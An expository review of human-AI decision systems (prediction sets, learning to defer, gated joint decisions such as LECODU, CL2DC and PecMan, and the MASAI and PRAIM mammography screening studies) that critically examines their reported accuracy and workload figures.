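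A higher guarantee means longer lists and harder choices, so the clinic has to find the level at which its staff do best. Straitouri and colleagues estimate that level from how often a person confuses each pair of labels. Suppose a dermatologist recognises 70% of melanomas and calls 20% of them moles. If the list contains only melanoma and mole, the estimated chance of choosing correctly is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20), or about 78%. If the right answer is on the list 95% of the time, the dermatologist's accuracy on melanomas rises from 70% to about 74%. At 90%, accuracy would stay at 70%.

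In the simulations, the system reduced the person's errors by about 80%, and the combination made at least 72% fewer errors than the model alone. The simulated people chose from the lists according to this same formula, so a proper test required real people.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who classified photographs using such lists. People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could also give an answer that wasn't on it.

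This is surprising, since the people with more freedom could have chosen not to use it, but a simple calculation helps explain the result. If the right label is on the list 95% of the time and people go outside the list in 10% of cases, at least half of those outside choices must be wrong. To benefit from the freedom, people have to recognise the few cases where the list omits the right label, which is the familiar problem of knowing when to distrust the AI.

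The experiment also gave a practical way to choose the length of the lists. Someone who picks the right label from a long list would presumably also pick it from a shorter list that still contained it. Each answer can therefore be used to evaluate several list lengths, which lets the researchers' algorithm find the best one with far fewer trials. The algorithm doesn't need a formula for how people choose, and it led to higher accuracy than the earlier method.

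*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) likewise reports that people can use prediction sets well. But ordinary photographs favour a compulsory list, because the person seldom knows anything that the model doesn't. A dermatologist who has just heard about a patient's unusual medication may be right to choose a diagnosis outside the list, and a compulsory list would then force her to give a wrong answer. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

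When a prediction set contains one label, the person has nothing to decide, so in effect the AI decides alone. When it contains every label, the person learns only that the AI couldn't narrow the case down, which is close to a deferral. If there are only two possible labels, such as healthy and diseased, the only other possibility is an empty set, which the researchers suggest replacing with a free choice. So there must be at least three possible labels for a prediction set to narrow the choice and still leave the person something to decide.

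### Switching between agreement and correction

The last design tries to manage people's trust. According to Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, an AI that corrects people too often loses its influence over them. In their model of behaviour, people who are confident keep their own answer. People who are unsure follow the AI with probability

r = 1 − (share of confident cases on which the AI disagreed with them).

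In this model, disagreeing with a confident person does no good, because they ignore the advice, and it makes them less likely to listen to the AI later. Suppose that when people are unsure, they are right 50% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI disagrees with them on 30% of the cases where they are confident, they follow it on 70% of the cases where they are unsure and get 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of those right. If it disagrees on only 5%, they follow it on 95% and get 78.5% right.

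The best model for earning trust would imitate people where they are confident, and the best model for correcting errors would focus on cases where people are unsure. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that when these two models differ, a single model trained for both purposes must trade one off against the other. They instead train two models and, for each case, show the answer from the more confident model. The system doesn't need an estimate of the person's confidence.

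The test used 4,054 photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often don't. The people were simulated, using confusion matrices and confidence estimates from a pilot study with 4,644 human labels. Alone, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

| Source of the advice | AI alone | Person with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
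| Model trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between agreement and correction | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching gave the best advice, 6.0 percentage points better than the ordinary model and 4.2 better than the single model trained for the team. (The paper's figures of 9% and 6% are relative increases.) The people improved by 10 points, but always accepting the system's answer would have added another 7.5. This is augmentation without complementarity, and on these figures the system should decide alone. The researchers had stopped training each model early so that the people would have something to contribute.

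The simulated people followed the same rule of trust that the design was based on, so the test shows how well switching works if that rule is true. The photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues gives reason to doubt it, because people changed their answers most when they were almost certain and the AI contradicted them. If confident people do listen, an AI that agrees with their mistakes fails to make some of its most useful corrections.

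Agreement can also do harm that the simulation leaves out. A doctor may take the AI's agreement as a second opinion and skip a further test, even though the model had learned to predict what doctors would say. Its agreement would then add little to the doctor's own judgement. Before using such a system, a hospital would have to tell its staff when advice came from the model trained to agree, and this might well reduce the trust the design is supposed to build.

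## Systems that choose among the three modes

Amin, Yin and Khanna's system chose which of two models should advise a person, but the person still decided every case. Other systems also choose whether to ask a person at all. For each case, a component called the *gate* picks the mode with the lowest estimated expected loss, including a penalty for using the person's time. These systems add joint decisions to the two options of learning to defer.

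These systems use a rule to combine the AI's and the person's answers in joint decisions, so the person does the same work under deferral and under a joint decision. Deferral can still help because the gate receives the image itself, while the combining rule usually receives only the AI's scores and the person's label, which may not show when to ignore the AI. Suppose an AI gives "healthy" a score of 0.99 on X-rays of patients with implants but is right on only 60% of them. The combining rule cannot distinguish these scores from more reliable scores of 0.99, but the gate can learn to recognise the implants and use the person's label alone.

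### LECODU: a price for each label

Zhang and colleagues designed LECODU (2024) to offer all three modes when several people are available. They first train an ordinary image classifier. A gate then assigns a probability to each option for who classifies the image. With three people there are seven options: the AI alone, the AI with one, two or three people, and one, two or three people without the AI. A small neural network combines the answers from the chosen option into a final label.

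Many medical datasets contain several experts' opinions but no certain answer, so LECODU learns from a consensus label. An algorithm called CROWDLAB estimates this label from the people's labels and the AI's predictions. On one set of photographs with three labels each, the consensus label was right 98% of the time, compared with 91% for a majority vote.

The training loss for each case is

(error of the merged answer against the consensus) + λ × (expected number of people asked).

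Cross-entropy measures the error and is large when the system gives the consensus label a low probability. If the gate gives a probability of 0.7 to the AI alone, 0.2 to the AI with one person and 0.1 to two people without the AI, the expected number of people is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. Raising λ increases the penalty for each human label, so the gate selects fewer people.

This controls the number of labels, and only indirectly the share of cases that the AI decides alone (its coverage). At 0.2 labels per image, coverage could be anywhere from 80%, if the gate sends each deferred image to one person, to 93%, if it sends each to three. The range is 60% to 87% at 0.4 labels per image, and 0% to 67% at one label per image.

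The table gives accuracy in percent. "Deferral only" is the best of several methods that choose between the AI and a person. The "joint only" method chooses between the AI alone and a joint decision.

| Images and people | Method | 0.2 labels per image | 0.4 labels | 1 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, real online workers (AI alone 97.41) | Deferral only | 98.24 | 97.81 | 95.46 |
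| | Joint only | 98.78 | 98.72 | 98.82 |
| | LECODU | 98.83 | 99.00 | 98.99 |
| Colon tissue, real pathologists (AI alone 82.44) | Deferral only | 87.79 | 92.09 | 99.76 |
| | Joint only | 95.82 | 98.82 | 99.86 |
| | LECODU | 98.13 | 99.44 | 99.86 |
| Everyday photographs, simulated people wrong half the time (AI alone 95.90) | Deferral only | 92.68 | 86.28 | 50.17 |
| | Joint only | 95.77 | 95.91 | 96.17 |
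| | LECODU | 95.95 | 96.06 | 96.12 |

Most of the advantage over deferral comes from joint decisions. Adding deferral to joint decisions gains at most 0.3 percentage points on the photographs. With the least reliable simulated people, LECODU beats the AI alone by 0.2 points or less, so the paper's claim of a significant improvement there is too strong.

The colon result is hard to believe, although it looks much better. The AI alone misclassifies 17.6% of the tissue images, and LECODU misclassifies 1.9% with 0.2 human labels per image. If the AI's answer stands on every image that no person labels, people must have corrected at least 15.7% of all the images while seeing at most 20% of them. At least 78% of the images the gate sent to people would then have to be ones the AI got wrong, and the gate would have had to find them without using any human label.

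Two of the printed examples add to the doubt. In both, the gate gives a probability of at least 0.9 to the AI deciding alone and the AI's label is wrong, yet the final answer is the label that most people chose. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how this happened. If people's labels influenced answers that count as AI-alone, the system used more human work than the table shows.

The standard for the colon images also favours people. A majority vote of the three pathologists matches 99% of the correct answers in the training set, so a system that asks all three can get nearly all of those answers from their votes alone.

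### Setting the AI's share during training

LECODU treats people as interchangeable and selects them at random. Its penalty for each label is also hard to set, because a small change can push coverage to 0% or 100%. CL2DC, a later system that Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, addresses both problems.

CL2DC has a classifier, a gate and a merging network. The gate selects the AI alone, a particular expert alone, or the AI with a particular expert, so with three experts it has seven options. The merging network receives the AI's probabilities, the expert's label and the expert's identity, so it can learn which experts' labels deserve more weight.

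The training loss is the average over cases of

sum over options of (gate's probability for the option) × (loss of the option),

plus a penalty for using the AI too little:

β × [max(0, ε − average probability of AI-alone mode)]².

Here ε is the coverage the hospital wants. If ε is 0.6 and the gate gives AI-alone mode an average probability of 0.4, the penalty is 0.04β. If the average is 0.7, there is no penalty. The weight β grows during training, so the system first learns to classify well and is then penalized more and more for missing the target. Without the penalty, the gate would rarely choose the AI alone, because the experts are usually more accurate and the rest of the loss doesn't count their time.

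The penalty acts on the average probability that the gate gives to AI-alone mode, which can differ from the share of cases the AI decides alone. Suppose the gate gives this mode a probability of 0.4 on every image and divides the rest evenly among six other options. The average is 40%, but the system always uses the most probable option, so the AI alone decides every image. A hospital would have to count the cases the AI decides alone to know their true share.

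Zhang and colleagues trained every method separately at five target coverage levels from 0% to 80%. Other researchers usually train one system and rank the test cases by the gate's score, as for a risk-coverage curve. Zhang and colleagues found that systems trained for 20% and 60% coverage gave quite different curves, so researchers could make a method look better by picking its best curve. They also object that a hospital can't rank patients who haven't arrived yet, but this objection is weaker because the hospital could choose the threshold from past cases.

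The accuracy at each level of coverage appears only in plots, but the preprint by Zhang and colleagues gives the area under each curve, which is the average accuracy across all levels. The deferral-only method in the table can choose among the experts.

| Images | Experts | AI alone | Deferral only | LECODU | CL2DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, 100 classes | 3 simulated | 73.42 | 78.84 | 81.17 | 88.88 |
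| Skin lesions | 2 simulated | 78.06 | 89.55 | 90.15 | 91.49 |
| Galaxies | 2 simulated | 85.24 | 92.38 | 92.67 | 93.57 |
| Colon tissue | 3 real | 72.65 | 87.93 | 85.71 | 88.91 |
| Mouse bone | 8 real | 78.12 | 82.31 | 82.47 | 85.27 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 3 real | 85.37 | 90.14 | 88.19 | 91.53 |

CL2DC is ahead in every test, but its average lead over deferral is larger with simulated experts (4.4 points) than with real ones (1.8 points). Its largest lead is on the photographs, where each simulated expert is always right on about a third of the subjects and wrong half the time on the others. Such consistent weaknesses are easier to learn than those of real people, as in the tests of learning to defer.

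LECODU does worse than deferral on two of the three datasets with real experts, even though it can choose among more modes. On those images, asking the right person helped more than having a third mode. LECODU's average of 85.71% on the colon tissue is far below the 98% or more reported in its paper. Zhang and colleagues changed the classifier and how the data was split, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives another reason to distrust the earlier figure.

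To find out what each mode adds, Zhang and colleagues removed them from CL2DC one at a time.

| Images | Without joint decisions | Without deferral | All three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies (simulated experts) | 92.37 | 92.80 | 93.57 |
| Mouse bone (real experts) | 84.05 | 84.45 | 85.27 |

In both cases, adding the third mode improves on the better pair by about 0.8 points. This is the cleanest evidence for offering all three, because nothing else about the system changes. At high coverage, joint decisions work better than deferral on the galaxies, but deferral works better on the mouse bones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that merging the AI's answer with a weak annotator's may lower accuracy on the mouse bones, since all eight annotators are only 84% to 86% accurate.

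Even the real experts had an unrealistic advantage, because the answer counted as correct in all three of their datasets is the annotators' majority vote. One of the colon pathologists agrees with that vote 99% of the time, so a gate can score very well by sending every case to that pathologist. If the majority is wrong, a system that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

Other designs are meant to make the gate's choice easier to understand. *DeCoDe* (2025) describes a system that translates each case into concepts a person can read, which the gate then uses to choose among the three modes. A doctor could then check why the gate sent them a case.

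### Patients for whom the model is less reliable

A model may be more accurate for some groups of patients than for others. PecMan, which Zhang and colleagues released in April 2026, uses this difference to choose among the three modes.

The system starts with one image network shared by all patients and adds a separate classifier for each group, such as men and women. A gate gives each classifier and the clinician a weight between 0 and 1, and the system uses those whose weights round to 1. If it selects only classifiers, the AI decides alone. If it selects only the clinician, it defers the case to them. If it selects both, a merging network combines their answers.

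In one example, the clinician and the classifier trained on men both label a woman's skin lesion malignant, while the classifier trained on women labels it benign. The gate gives the clinician a weight of 0.61, the classifier trained on men 0.21, and the classifier trained on women 0.85. It therefore drops the classifier trained on men, and the merging network correctly labels the lesion benign.

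The system needs a patient's group as input only during training. After that, it chooses a classifier for the patient based on the image. On the skin lesions at 50% coverage, about 70% of the images sent to a classifier went to the one for the patient's own sex. The other classifier usually did adequately, so these mismatches were less serious than they sound.

In training, PecMan multiplies the ordinary loss on each image by

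(1 − c) × (weight for a difficult image) + c × (weight for an unusual group),

with c = 0.5 when it trains the gate. The first weight is larger when the model does badly on the image. The second is larger when the losses in the patient's group differ more from those of patients in general. That difference has no direction, so a group on which the model does unusually *well* also gets extra weight.

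A constraint requires the average total weight on the classifiers to be at least ε, which only loosely fixes the AI's share. In another example in the paper, the two classifiers have weights of 0.73 and 0.82 and the clinician has 0.57, so all three take part. This image adds 1.55 to the classifiers' total weight, although the AI doesn't decide it alone. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of skin lesions sent to clinicians did follow the budget, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this.

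FairHAI, a benchmark built to test PecMan, draws on four public collections of medical images. It measures each system's AUC for separating sick patients from healthy ones, and a second score that subtracts a penalty for differences between groups. The table shows both, averaged over all levels of coverage. "Fair deferral" is learning to defer with a fairness term added to the loss.

| Images (groups) | Score | Fair deferral | LECODU | PecMan |
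|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (sex) | AUC | 93.97 | 94.60 | 97.63 |
| | After penalty | 93.61 | 94.44 | 97.21 |
| Mammograms (age) | AUC | 91.95 | 92.12 | 92.91 |
| | After penalty | 88.57 | 88.63 | 89.70 |
| Chest X-rays (race) | AUC | 90.97 | 91.20 | 93.01 |
| | After penalty | 90.84 | 90.96 | 92.22 |

PecMan has the best score after the penalty in every row, mostly because it is more accurate overall. Its penalty for treating groups unequally is larger than the other two systems' penalties on the skin lesions (0.42) and the chest X-rays (0.79). It is slightly smaller only on the mammograms, at 3.21 against 3.38 and 3.49.

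Choosing the better decider for each patient can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Suppose a clinician is right 90% of the time for both men and women, and an AI is right 97% of the time for men and 85% for women. If the AI decides for men and the clinician for women, neither group is worse off than with the clinician alone, but accuracy is now 7 points higher for men than for women. Zhang and colleagues prove that a good gate brings each group's loss close to what the best decider for each case would achieve. If every available decider is worse for one group, that group still does worse.

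The clinicians in the benchmark were all simulated. On three of the four collections, they were equally accurate for every group and made errors at random, regardless of how difficult the image was. On the mammograms, FairHAI set their accuracy at 92% for women up to 55 and 98% for older women. The benchmark can therefore compare algorithms under the same conditions, but it can't show that deferral protects patients whom the AI serves badly, because real clinicians may have trouble with the same patients.

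### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every breast-screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and that the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

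On both routes, radiologists made the decision with the AI's help, and no woman received a result from the AI alone. The gate chose how many radiologists to advise, as LECODU chooses between advising one person and three.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. With two readers for the other 10%, that implies an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. This is 45% fewer readings, close to the measured 44% fall in reading workload.

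*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from July 2026, gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The difference was less clear in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, for which *Augmentation or erosion?* reports rates of 6.1 and 5.1, just short of a statistically significant difference. In that analysis, 1.5% of women in each group had false alarms.

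A higher detection rate could include harmless cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The final analysis therefore looked at *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give these results after two years of follow-up:

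| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced (T2+) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it didn't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers.

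The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, so with AI it is roughly 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. If interval cancers had fallen to 1.55 but detection had stayed at 5.0, sensitivity would have been 76.3%, about a third of the actual increase over standard screening. According to the position paper, the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but two years of follow-up can't show how many of those cancers would have become dangerous.

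The trial supports replacing a second radiologist with AI help for most women. It can't show whether the benefit came from the routing or from the marks on the images, because the AI group received both. It also didn't test whether the remaining radiologist could leave the lowest-risk mammograms to the AI.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send the mammogram to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This works like a combining rule until the meeting, where people make the final decision. The study found it better than conventional reading, though it still uses two radiologists.

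### PRAIM: no prediction when the AI is unsure

The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, used a different design. The AI marked mammograms as normal or suspicious only when it was confident, and otherwise gave no prediction. Its suspicious predictions served as a safety net against missed cancers.

Radiologists therefore decided jointly with the AI on mammograms where it was confident, while the uncertain cases came close to deferral. In those cases, the radiologist could tell that the AI was not confident but saw no score that might sway the reading. Withholding the score fits the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where uncertain predictions made radiologists perform worse. However, their best policy would let the AI decide alone on images it was confident were normal, whereas here radiologists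 read those images too.

PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, of whom 260,739 had AI-supported screening, according to *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports the study's main results.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
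| Women recalled for further tests | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 30.7 | 32.6 |

The last row is the difference between the first two. Per 1,000 women, radiologists with AI found one more cancer and recalled about two fewer healthy women. The share of biopsies that found cancer also rose, from 59.2% to 64.5%, so the radiologists didn't find the extra cancers by ordering further tests less selectively.

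PRAIM is larger than MASAI and closer to everyday practice, but it didn't assign women to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in their risk of cancer or in the radiologists who read their mammograms. PRAIM also kept double reading, so AI could save work only by making each reading faster, not by removing one of the two readers as MASAI did. PRAIM's count of cancers found at screening doesn't show whether fewer cancers appeared later, which MASAI's follow-up measured.

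Denmark also saw better results with AI in its national programme. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women, and the reading workload fell by 33.5%. This comparison wasn't randomised either, but together with the Swedish trial, the results make it unlikely that the benefit depends on one country's radiologists or one way of routing.

### Automate, delegate or advise

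None of the screening programmes let the AI decide alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) included that option in an online experiment in which people fact-checked statements. It examined which statements to automate, which to give to a person, and when that person should see the AI's prediction.

Their method requires a curve that shows how often people are right after seeing each level of the AI's calibrated confidence. The curve includes the effects of ignoring good advice, trusting bad advice and making less effort, so the method doesn't require a theory of how people think.

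Suppose the AI is 95% sure that a statement is false, and people who see this prediction are right 90% of the time. Automating the decision is better by 5 points and takes nobody's time. If the AI is only 55% sure and people who see that are right 72% of the time, a person should decide. (These figures are invented.)

The same curve helps to decide whether to show people the AI's prediction. Suppose the AI gives each statement in one group a 50% chance of being true and each statement in another, equally large group a 70% chance. People who see these figures are right 72% of the time for the first group and 78% for the second, an average of 75%. If people who are told only the average probability, 60%, are right 73% of the time, it is better to show the separate figures.

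In the experiment, the best policy automated the statements on which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Under the definitions used here, handling the uncertain statements this way counts as advice, not deferral, because people saw the prediction. But showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from automation.

People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. They also tried less hard when the AI was confident. Both problems make the AI's advice least useful in the cases where it could help most, and letting the AI decide those cases alone avoids them. Once the AI has decided the cases it is confident about, its predictions on the rest are close to chance, so even a person who used them perfectly would learn little.

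The fact-checking results agree with the radiology experiment on the confident cases but only partly on the uncertain ones. Radiologists did better without the AI's uncertain predictions, while fact-checkers did at least as well with them. This may be because the radiologists were looking for uncommon findings, which made double counting harmful, whereas a prediction near 50% on a true-or-false question gives people little reason to change their judgment.

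*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied a similar task for a different purpose, rating whether an AI's answers are factually correct so that developers can train and check models. It used another AI's rating when that AI's confidence was high and a person's rating when it was low. This combination was more accurate than using only the AI or only people.

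The basic approach is to let the AI decide alone when it is confident and defer to a person when it is uncertain. As AI raters improve, people will outperform them on fewer answers, so the share of answers that people should rate will shrink.

Jain and colleagues then gave the people an AI assistant, which improved their accuracy further. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own label, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

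Both studies therefore support letting the AI decide confident cases alone, but they differ in the help they give people with uncertain ones. A fact-checker learns almost nothing from a prediction of 55%, but can settle the question with a relevant document, even one the AI couldn't interpret. Showing the document without the AI's prediction also keeps the person's judgement more independent, which should reduce the double counting that hurt the radiologists.
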